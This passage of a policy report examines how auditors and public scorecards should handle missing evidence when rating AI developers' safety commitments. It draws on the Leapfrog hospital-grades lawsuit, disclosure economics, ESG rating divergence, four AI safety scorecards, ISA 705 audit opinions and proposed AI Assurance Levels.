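Leapfrog came to think that this unfairly rewarded hospitals for not answering. In autumn 2024 it replaced the average with a score called "Limited Achievement", based on the lowest score of any participating hospital on each measure. Across the four measures, these scores added up to 60 points out of 400. Participating hospitals averaged 362 in spring 2025, and none had the lowest score on all four.

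Re-weighting made the effect larger. All seven gaps were in one half of the grade. For a participating hospital, that half consisted of 24% for the four measures, 11% for the three that Leapfrog left out for non-participating hospitals, and 15% for federal data. Without the 11%, Leapfrog scaled up the remaining 39% to fill the half, so the four measures rose to 24 × 50/39, or 31% of the grade. Much of the 11% therefore went to scores that Leapfrog had made up, although re-weighting is supposed to shift weight onto things the rater knows.

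Five Florida hospitals sued Leapfrog over their grades. In spring 2024 they had three Cs and two Ds, and that autumn all five had Ds or Fs. Two expert witnesses recalculated the grades and disagreed about whether the filled-in scores had made a difference. Leapfrog's expert dropped the four scores and re-weighted the rest, and the grades stayed poor. The hospitals' expert gave the hospitals the average on all seven missing measures. The judge, Donald Middlebrooks, found the evidence inconclusive, although he thought several facts favoured the hospitals.

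Leapfrog also had a rule against grading any hospital with more than six missing measures. These hospitals were missing seven, but Leapfrog filled in four and no longer counted those as missing, so it graded the hospitals anyway. A publisher that sets a minimum level of coverage should count only the commitments that were actually examined.

In March 2026 Middlebrooks ruled that the grades were unfair and deceptive under Florida's consumer protection law. He accepted that filling gaps can be sound, but called Leapfrog's version "neither reliable nor defensible". Much of his reasoning concerned what readers could see. Leapfrog's website presented the grades as measures of safety performance. One witness needed 23 clicks to reach the note explaining that Leapfrog had assigned a score, and only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document describing the method. In his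 view, publishing the method was not enough when the grade itself gave the wrong impression.

The penalty may well have encouraged participation, which rose from 73% to 79% after the change. But participation had been only 64% in 2023, so it was probably rising already. The judge saw no evidence that the penalty had made any hospital safer.

Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, objected that the decision puts ratings of every kind at risk (Mayer, 2026, *U.S. judge rules Leapfrog's safety ratings were unfair to nonparticipating hospitals*). Leapfrog then switched to the last of the six options, and in May it gave no grade to about 450 hospitals that had not participated (Mayer, 2026, *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*). It filed its opening brief in the appeal on 10 September (The Leapfrog Group, 2026).

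A publisher of AI audits shouldn't draw broad conclusions from one ruling under one state's law, especially while it is under appeal. Leapfrog compared the hospitals to students who hadn't shown their work in an exam, and Middlebrooks replied that they had never enrolled in the class. By contrast, an AI developer that publishes safety commitments and hires an auditor has agreed to be assessed, so it has less of a complaint if it loses marks for withholding evidence. A developer rated by an organisation it never agreed to work with is closer to the hospitals' position.

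### Whether silence is bad news

Leapfrog defended its low scores partly by arguing that hospitals decline to report because they have poor results to hide. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a well-known economic argument for interpreting silence this way.

In a simple model of disclosure, each company's safety is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. A company can prove its number or stay silent, but it can't lie. If every company stayed silent, buyers would expect the average of 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would do better to disclose. The average among the silent companies would then be 2, so those with a 3 would disclose too. That would lower the average to 1.5, so those with a 2 would also disclose. Only companies with a 1 would have nothing to gain, so buyers could assume that a silent company was one of the worst. If companies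 really behaved this way, a publisher could score every undisclosed commitment as a failure and usually be right.

The argument holds only if disclosure is free, companies know their own number, buyers know that the companies know it, and buyers follow the reasoning through. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the last condition in a laboratory game where one player had private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted the others' reactions accurately on average, and those who expected silence to go unpunished withheld more.

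Trusting silence even a little too much leads to large errors. If buyers in the five-number example treated silence as a 2.5, companies with a 1 or a 2 would stay silent. Those companies average 1.5, so buyers would overrate them by a full point. Readers of safety audits seldom learn what was behind a gap, so they rarely get feedback that might correct this kind of error. Publishers therefore have good reason to build some scepticism into the score, at least for gaps the developer chose to leave.

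But a company may also stay silent because disclosure takes a lot of work. Binder testified that the Leapfrog survey takes about two weeks of staff time. The five hospitals stopped answering it during the Covid-19 pandemic. They last took part in 2021, when they scored 370 out of 400 on the four disputed measures. According to the order filed with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, neither Leapfrog nor its expert had analysed whether skipping the survey predicts poor performance on these measures. Two weeks a year is not a lot for a hospital, so skipping the survey may still have been a sign of poor performance. Leapfrog could have checked the scores of hospitals that joined after the penalty came in. If they scored about as well as the hospitals that had always taken part, they had probably not been hiding much before, though they might also have improved in order to join.

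Disclosure is harder or riskier for some commitments than for others. An AI developer can show the date of a report with almost no effort or risk, but giving outsiders details of how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Silence about the date is therefore much more suspicious than silence about those protections.

### Scoring a gap by its cause

A publisher should therefore score each of the 30 unexamined commitments according to why it was not examined, rather than apply a single rule to all of them. A developer should never score better by causing a commitment to go unexamined than by failing the examination, and it shouldn't lose marks for a gap it could not have prevented.

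| Reason for the gap | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Not selected | The auditor had no room for it this year | Treat as unknown and show a range |
| Not applicable | A promise about releasing model weights, from a developer that released none | Remove from the total |
| Not yet triggered | A promise to halt if a model reaches a threshold that none has reached | Remove from the total and report on preparations separately |
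| Too vague to test | A promise to take "appropriate" care | Give no credit, but do not call it a breach |
| Not disclosed | The developer has not released evidence that it could release safely | Give no credit |
| Access refused | The auditor asked for evidence and the developer said no | Give no credit and report the refusal |

The auditor should assign the reason each commitment was not examined, because developers will prefer reasons that don't lower their scores. "Not yet triggered" needs particular care. If a developer has promised to halt when its model reaches a dangerous level of ability, but hasn't tested whether the model has reached that level, it can't show that the commitment hasn't been triggered. The auditor should classify that commitment as undisclosed until it sees the test results.

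Vague commitments are the hardest to score fairly. Leaving them out would reward vagueness, while counting them as breaches would accuse the developer of something the auditor has not found. Giving them no credit avoids both problems, and the developer can rewrite the promise so that it can be scored. But the developer could also raise its score by deleting the promise or replacing it with something precise but trivial. The publisher should list any commitments removed or replaced since the last audit, so that readers can judge whether anything valuable was lost.

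Some refusals are legitimate, for example when privacy law or export controls prevent the developer from granting access. If the developer offers a good enough substitute, such as access on its premises, the auditor can still examine the commitment. If the law rules out every substitute, the commitment is better treated as unknown. A refusal may also affect the auditor's formal opinion on the whole company, which is separate from the score.

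In the running example, suppose the 30 unexamined commitments include 19 that the auditor did not select, 2 that are not applicable, 3 that have not been triggered, 2 that are too vague, 2 for which the developer has not disclosed evidence, and 2 for which it has refused access. Removing the 5 that are not applicable or have not been triggered leaves 35 of the 40 commitments. Without using any earlier ratings, the developer gets credit for the 8 it met, and it could have met up to 19 more, the ones the auditor did not select. Its range is therefore 8/35 to 27/35, or 23% to 77%, compared with 20% to 95% when the reasons were not distinguished.

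The main effect is on the upper end of the range, which the developer can raise by almost 3 points for each commitment it opens to examination or makes testable. This gives the developer a reason to do so even if it isn't sure of passing. The 19 commitments that the auditor didn't select still account for most of the uncertainty, and only further examinations or a random draw can reduce that uncertainty.

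Refusals matter even more when the auditor has drawn its sample at random. Suppose the auditor draws 12 commitments, and the developer refuses access to 2 and meets 8 of the other 10. The pass rate is 80% if the auditor leaves out the refusals and 67% if it counts them as failures. Replacing the refused commitments with easier ones without disclosing it would be worse still. The developer would then have partly chosen its own sample, and the calculations for random samples would no longer apply.

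The publisher should also show the reason next to the score. Leapfrog did this for some measures, with a question mark and the words "Declined to Report", but displayed its assigned scores on the same kind of gauge as real ones. Middlebrooks considered this misleading, and a different symbol would easily avoid the problem.

### Averages, minimum rules and caps

Once each commitment has a score, the publisher has to combine the scores. Most ratings average them, which lets strong results in one area make up for weak results in another. This is a poor fit for safety. A developer that kept 39 of its 40 commitments but failed to protect its model weights would score 97.5%, even though that failure could be catastrophic.

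Under a minimum rule, the overall score is the lowest score in any area. A cap is a compromise in which the publisher averages the scores but limits the total if a critical area falls short. Suppose the publisher caps the total at 60% if security scores below 50% or if nobody has examined it. A developer that scores 95% on testing, 90% on safeguards, 95% on governance and 40% on security would then receive at most 60%.

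| Rule | Overall score with all four areas examined | Overall score if security is unexamined and left out |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80% | 93% |
| Minimum | 40% | 90% |
| Average with cap | 60% | 60% |

The minimum rule is the strictest of the three when the auditor sees everything, but the easiest to exploit when it doesn't. Hiding security raises the developer's score by 50 points, because only the lowest score counts. With the cap, the developer gains nothing by hiding security, and a developer with good security has a strong reason to let the auditor examine it.

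Almost every developer would also eventually fail a minimum rule applied to 40 separate commitments. A developer with an independent 98% chance of keeping each commitment would keep all 40 only 45% of the time. Such a rule gives a developer no credit for improving anything except its weakest area. The certifiers described in the previous section partly avoid these problems by distinguishing major faults, which block a certificate, from minor ones.

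Caps also have a drawback, which is that small differences near the threshold have large effects. If the developer's security score rose from 49% to 51%, its total would jump from 60% to 83%, and the auditor would face a lot of pressure over those two points. It makes sense to reserve caps for a few commitments whose failure would be very dangerous, and to publish the thresholds before the audit begins. The fixed core of commitments that the auditor examines every year is a natural choice, since none of them should ever be skipped for lack of room.

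### How much coverage matters in corporate ratings

The best evidence on how much weights matter comes from companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which investors use to choose shares. Different agencies often give the same company very different ESG ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies and found an average correlation of 0.54 between pairs of agencies, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings.

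"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" sorted all 709 indicators behind the ratings into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety. It then estimated how each agency combined its category scores, and divided the disagreement between agencies into three parts. Differences in scope, where one agency covers a category and another leaves it out, accounted for 38%. Differences in measurement, where agencies judge the same category differently, accounted for 56%. Differences in how much weight agencies gave each category accounted for only 6%.

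Only 10 of the 64 categories appeared in all six ratings, so agencies were often rating different things under one name. Two AI auditors who examined different sets of 10 commitments would have the same problem. Agreeing on a common core of commitments would help more than agreeing on weights, which would do little. The larger share of disagreement due to measurement suggests the auditors should also agree on how to test each commitment, since they can reach opposite verdicts on the same conduct.

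The exact split depends on how finely one divides the categories. Berg and colleagues note that if they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had nothing in common and scope would have explained all the disagreement. They got similar results with categories drawn up by an accounting standards body, and with data from another year, so the broad pattern seems solid. The small figure for weights is an average across many companies, and weights can matter a great deal in a single case, such as a developer whose only failure is in security.

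Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scored a company highly in one category was more likely to score it highly in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after they controlled for the company and the category. This matters for any publisher that fills gaps with the average of the examined commitments. If an auditor's general impression of a developer influences each verdict, the 10 results will look more consistent than the developer's conduct is, and extrapolating from them will seem safer than it should. Having different people judge different commitments, without seeing each other's results, would reduce the problem.

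## How public scorecards rate AI developers from incomplete evidence

People who compile public scorecards constantly face missing evidence, because companies don't have to answer their questions. Four recent scorecards deal with this in different ways. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept promises they made to the US government. SaferAI, a research non-profit, graded the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much 13 companies disclose about their main models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope, with outside experts grading nine companies' safety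 practices as a whole.

| Scorecard | Subject | Evidence accepted | Graders | If evidence is missing | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Eight White House commitments, split into 30 indicators | Companies' own public documents | Two of the researchers | No point | 13% to 83% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks, on 65 weighted criteria | The text of the framework | Four SaferAI researchers | 0% for anything not mentioned | 8% to 34% |
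| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure, on 100 indicators | Public information and reports written for the index | Two team members | No point, with some exceptions | 14 to 95 out of 100 |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices, on 37 indicators | Public information, news reports and a survey | Seven outside experts | Each expert decides | 0.33 to 2.66 out of 4.3 |

### A zero when the search finds nothing

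The White House commitments covered subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated pictures. Fifteen companies signed them in 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A score of zero means their "search process did not surface such documentation".

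OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with 4. The average was 53%. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and it accounts for 7 of the 30 indicators. The researchers acknowledge that on the other 23, a company could have done what it promised and still scored zero because it hadn't published the evidence. Apple also had only five months to publish before the cut-off, while every other company had at least 15.

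Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. Some of the eleven may have poor security, and others may just not describe it in public. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a few may have had little to protect.

The researchers did the opposite for the commitment on labelling AI-generated audio and pictures, giving full marks rather than none to companies it didn't apply to. Half of the 16 companies made no models that produce either, and they received all four points. If one of these companies scored 11 out of 30, or 37%, removing the commitment would lower its score to 7 out of 26, or 27%.

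Wan and colleagues also give no points for information a company doesn't disclose, but they have a better reason, because they set out to measure disclosure. Their 100 yes-or-no indicators range from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Every company could contest its scores before publication. The average score was 41, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14.

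They make a sensible exception for information that a company doesn't have. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, so it gets the point if it says so and names the supplier that does know. It generally also gets the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the developer is clear about the terms.

Readers can easily mistake a transparency score for a safety score. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments but got 35 for transparency, which is below average. IBM scored only 53% on those commitments. Many of the transparency indicators cover topics such as water use and the cost of training, which reveal little about whether a model is dangerous.

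### A zero when the promise is not in the text

Stelling and colleagues are missing almost no evidence, because they rate only the frameworks themselves, which are public. They compare each one with criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means a criterion "is not mentioned at all". Vague wording lowers a score, so a company that "may consider" a step scores lower than one that promises to take it.

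Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from across the 12 frameworks would still score only 51%.

A low score here means that a company's promises are missing or weak, though the company may be doing more than it has promised. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Stelling and colleagues don't count such research if the company's framework leaves it out, because the company may have dropped the practice since.

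A company can also do less than it has promised. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Since Stelling and colleagues take frameworks at face value, breaking the promise did not lower xAI's score. They also check whether a framework describes a process but not whether the process is good, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold that is too high to detect any danger.

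These ratings therefore help more in deciding whether a set of commitments is worth auditing than in predicting what the audit would find. Reviewers for the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices.

SaferAI also has a possible conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasoning for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check them for favouritism.

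### Gaps left to the graders' judgement

For its summer 2026 scorecard, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. It gave the evidence to seven experts in AI research and governance, who graded each company from A+ to F in up to six areas. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so each expert decided which mattered most. It averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

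The published method has no general rule for missing evidence, and the experts treated it differently. When they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F. On safety frameworks, four companies had published nothing to grade. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

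Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey. This could lower a company's grades, because answering is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing and because the experts had less evidence in other areas, especially whistleblowing, the subject of 16 of the questions. Even so, Alibaba Cloud got a D- for governance, higher than the F given to Z.ai, which did answer.

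The Future of Life Institute had no indicator for one important subject, the security of model weights. It says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting them, because companies rarely disclose this. The experts could still give credit for what a framework promises about security. The same lack of disclosure produced eleven zeros in the White House study, but here it did not lower the companies' scores.

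Expert judgement let the panel take account of lawsuits over deaths and of xAI's reported generation of sexual images of minors, which a checklist of published policies would miss. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much of an F comes from unfavourable evidence and how much from a lack of evidence. The grades also depend on who the experts are. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the panel share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, which a company could decline to do without breaking any of its own safety commitments.

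### What a low score can mean

Mistral ranked last for several reasons, including poor results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that outsiders can run on a model. Those results are evidence about the model itself and don't depend on how much Mistral publishes about its practices.

Mistral also has no published safety framework. This is worse than never having promised one, because Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among six companies that pledged at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish a framework and had not done so. The experts had little evidence about whistleblowing at Mistral, which may have a decent internal policy or none at all.

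Mistral objects to the whole approach. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts, since businesses that download its models can build in whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair point about some of the benchmarks, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. Mistral also didn't use the survey to make its case, although the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "we reached out many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

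A score can also be low because the graders missed something. Wan and colleagues tested this on the six companies that had not written reports by having an AI agent search for the same information as their own team. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on 8. Not all of the agent's finds would have changed a score, and people had to discard its false leads. But the team's researchers were experienced and had spent weeks searching, so a zero for "nothing found" is probably wrong fairly often.

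### Scores that move when conduct does not

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points on the 2025 transparency index, reaching a final score of 66, during the weeks when companies could respond to their initial scores. The average gain was almost 10 points. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures, and the index team made a few changes to keep its scoring consistent. AI21 Labs probably did not change how it builds models in that time.

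The average for the whole index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but the team relied on what companies had already published in 2023 and on reports that companies wrote for the index in 2024. Much of the rise came from information that companies first made public in those reports.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the questions changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were reworked from old ones and 9 stayed the same. Some also became stricter. A company could once get a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

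Mistral's score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025. The nine unchanged indicators can account for at most 9 of those 37 points. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, but the team compiled the 2025 report. The 2025 score was also for a closed model, while anyone could download the model rated in 2024. Mistral disclosed less in 2025, but the two scores aren't enough to tell how much less.

Comparing companies with each other helps somewhat. Meta and IBM each wrote their own reports in both years and faced the same new questions. Meta fell from 60 to 31 while IBM rose from 64 to 95, so stricter criteria can't fully explain Meta's fall. Wan and colleagues also found that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model and no longer disclosed some things it had disclosed about Llama 2. The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing answers to the same question. For example, OpenAI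 named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a supplier in 2025.

The AI Safety Index is more stable, since 35 of its 37 indicators come from the previous edition, but small changes in grade still mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and is still listed as a C+ in the report's discussion of the results. One of the seven experts was new. If a new expert marked a company one step (0.3 points) below the average of the other six in every area, the company's overall score would fall by 0.04, twice OpenAI's shortfall. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, could also have lowered OpenAI's score.

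xAI's fall from a D to an F is larger, but it also has more than one possible cause. xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition, and the experts criticised both its conduct and its weak testing. Without their individual grades, nobody outside the institute can separate these effects.

The editions of SaferAI's scorecard are not comparable, because the first, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents and the new one covers only frameworks. Anthropic's 34% score is also based on a May 2025 version of its policy, which the company has since rewritten.

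Publishers could avoid much of this confusion by scoring companies under both the old and new criteria whenever they change the criteria. That would be extra work, but AI agents can now do much of the searching. If publishers don't do this, readers should rely on comparisons within one edition and treat a trend as real only if the answer to the same question changed from one edition to the next.

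### Whether to count silence as failure

The main argument for giving companies no credit for undisclosed practices is that it prompts them to disclose more. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found no public information from 11 of 16 companies on how they protect model weights. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft, and they attribute some of the new disclosures to their own index. The two studies covered different companies and used different tests, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. But the eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, so companies can evidently describe some of their security measures without revealing much sensitive detail.

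Raters also have to mark companies down for silence, or honest companies will suffer by comparison. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing relates to its internal use of new models. It said that outside testers finished only after the company had used the models broadly inside for a period. The institute then publicly recommended that OpenAI examine the risks of internal use earlier. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they avoided that criticism by saying nothing. OpenAI still scored highest on risk assessment, so its candour can't have hurt its rating much. If raters gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt, companies would be less willing to answer in future.

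However, a score that treats silence as failure partly measures how much a company publishes. Stelling and colleagues stopped rating model cards and research papers partly because large companies publish more of them. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all large or well-funded developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The six may well have kept more of their promises, but they also have more staff to document what they did.

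On the transparency index, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those that did not averaged 25. Three companies that sell mainly to other businesses, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, account for most of the difference. The other four that wrote reports averaged 36.5, less than the 46 that Anthropic got without writing one. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators where writing a report should make no difference, such as whether the model's weights are open. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that wrote reports therefore seem to be more open in general, though the gap is smaller than in the overall scores.

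Penalties for silence can also drive companies away. Fourteen companies wrote reports for the transparency index in 2024. For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies and only seven wrote reports. It rated six of the other 16 anyway because of their importance. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, have no score, so a company that refused to take part could get no score instead of a bad one. A scorecard that counts silence as failure should at least list the companies that refused.

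Even when a company deserves no credit for staying silent, the publisher of a scorecard still has to describe the result accurately. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that Apple had met 4 of the 30 indicators, but this doesn't show that it broke its commitments on the other 26. Only someone with access to Apple's records and staff could find out how many of those it had met.

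## What an auditor may conclude about the whole company

An auditor with access to a developer's records can often find out whether the developer kept a particular commitment, which scorecard makers usually can't. But most readers want a conclusion about the whole company, and the auditor has seen only part of it. Financial auditors have detailed rules for this situation because they give one opinion on a whole set of accounts after checking only some of the supporting evidence.

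### A fault found and evidence not obtained

*International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, sets the international rules for auditors who can't give a clean opinion. The American equivalent is *AS 3105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Both standards distinguish between finding that the accounts are wrong and lacking the evidence to tell whether they are.

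Under ISA 705, the auditor then chooses an opinion by judging whether the problem is material and whether it is pervasive. A problem is material if it is big enough to matter to readers of the accounts. It is pervasive if it affects more than particular items, or if those items make up a substantial part of the accounts.

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
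| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a stated matter. In an adverse opinion, it rejects them. In a disclaimer, it gives no opinion.

Suppose an auditor is reporting on a developer's commitments to test its models, and the developer released four models this year. If the developer skipped one minor test on one model, the auditor would give a qualified opinion. If the developer released all four untested, the auditor would give an adverse opinion. If the records for one model were missing, the auditor would again give a qualified opinion, but it would write "except for the possible effects" of the gap, because it doesn't know whether anything went wrong. If the auditor saw no test records at all, it would decline to give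 an opinion, which is called a disclaimer.

An auditor can't use a disclaimer to avoid reporting faults. The PCAOB doesn't let an auditor disclaim an opinion because of faults it believes it has found, and ISA 705 requires an auditor that disclaims to still describe any other faults it knows about. In the running example, the auditor must therefore name the two breaches it found, even if it gives no opinion on the company as a whole.

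"Pervasive" is harder to define for safety commitments. Securing the model weights may be only one commitment out of 40, but if a thief can copy the weights, many of the other safeguards stop mattering. Financial auditors face similar cases, and the model reports in ISA 705 include a disclaimer caused by missing evidence about a single element of the accounts. An auditor of an AI developer could reasonably disclaim an opinion on the whole company because it saw no evidence about the security of the weights. The auditor will also have to judge which breaches are material, much as auditors in Illinois will have to judge whether a developer has "substantially complied".

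An audit can be narrow without being obstructed. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor hired to report only on a company's balance sheet has full access to the information behind it. There is no scope limitation, so the auditor can give a clean opinion on the balance sheet. By the same logic, an auditor hired to report on 10 commitments can give an opinion on those 10, but an auditor hired to report on all 40 who sees evidence on only 10 should disclaim an opinion. The two auditors may have done the same work, so readers need to know what the developer hired the auditor to report on.

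Both standards also restrict "piecemeal" opinions. An auditor that disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole generally can't approve individual items in them, because readers might notice the approvals and overlook the disclaimer. Applying this rule strictly to AI audits would suppress a lot of useful information, since a customer may care about only a few of the commitments. But a developer with eight passes and a disclaimer would probably advertise the passes. The best compromise is to publish the individual results, but only after a prominent statement that the auditor has no opinion on the whole.

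### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor must also say how confident it is. For reasonable assurance, it does enough work to state a conclusion directly, such as "the developer tested every model before release". For limited assurance, it does less work and usually reports only that it saw nothing to suggest otherwise. A hurried reader can easily think the two statements mean the same thing.

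The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of large online platforms, describes reasonable assurance as a "high but not absolute" level of confidence, but does not attach a percentage to it.

Assurance applies only to the statement the auditor makes. An auditor with reasonable assurance about 10 commitments has none about the other 30 unless it can justify extrapolating. To be 95% confident that the developer had breached no more than 2 of the 40, the auditor would need to draw 25 at random, examine each reliably and find no breaches. A sample of 10 would be too small to support that claim.

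### Whether a refusal counts as a breach

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should "make adverse inferences" when a company withholds something from them without adequate justification, and they cite both accounting standards as established practice. In law, an adverse inference usually means assuming that withheld evidence would have been unfavourable to whoever withheld it.

Neither standard goes that far. Under ISA 705, an auditor facing a serious restriction first asks management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor generally tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. If they could be pervasive and a qualification wouldn't convey how serious the situation is, the auditor withdraws from the audit if it can and otherwise disclaims an opinion.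 It can't give an adverse opinion at any stage, because that requires enough evidence that the accounts are wrong.

The PCAOB treats refusals more severely than accidental gaps, since an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes a significant restriction. A disclaimer still means that the auditor doesn't know. The rules have not become stricter recently. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), Ireland's newly revised version, has the same steps for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

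ISA 705 comes closest to an adverse inference where it notes that a restriction may affect the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud. A suspicious auditor may look harder elsewhere or reconsider whether to keep the client, but it can't report a fault it hasn't found. Brundage and colleagues may mean only that a refusal should affect the opinion, which is right, but if they mean that the auditor should presume a breach, they are proposing something new.

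A presumption of breach might still be a good idea, because it would remove the advantage of refusing access. Without it, a developer that has breached a commitment can avoid a finding of breach by keeping the auditor out, which leaves the auditor with no conclusion. Lenders and stock exchanges expect clean accounts, so a disclaimer is a serious problem for a listed company. It might do much less harm to an AI developer, especially in a voluntary audit.

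The presumption that a refusal indicates a breach may be wrong, depending on how often developers refuse access for innocent reasons. As an invented example, suppose 15 of every 100 commitments are in breach, and developers refuse access to 60% of those but only 10% of the commitments they have kept. They would refuse access to 9 breached commitments and 8.5 kept ones, so a refused commitment would be in breach about half the time. If they refused access to only 1% of kept commitments, a refused commitment would be in breach 91% of the time.

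Brundage and colleagues partly address this by limiting the inference to unjustified refusals and proposing arbitration when the auditor and developer disagree. An auditor that adopts the idea should list these commitments as "presumed not met", separately from the breaches it has found, and publish the developer's reason for refusing.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues estimated costs for four depths of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels. The levels also describe how much confidence an audit gives. They differ in how much time the auditor spends, how much it can see and how much it must take on trust.

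| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a system, with some safeguards switched off, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
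| 2, moderate | Months or longer; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its approval procedure for one release |
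| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Records of computing use confirm that there were no secret training runs above an agreed size |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company obeyed agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities |

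In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The example conclusion for the first level covers one system, and the example for the second covers one release. A customer could not tell from either whether the developer keeps its commitments in general.

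Level 2 also falls short of what a financial auditor means by reasonable assurance, because the AI auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. A financial auditor plans its work to detect material errors in the accounts, whether they come from mistakes or from fraud.

An auditor that draws a conclusion about the whole company also assumes that the areas it sampled are representative. If it chose some areas because they are core, some for their risk and some at random, this assumption is fair only for the random ones. The auditor should state the assumption in its report and explain why it is reasonable.

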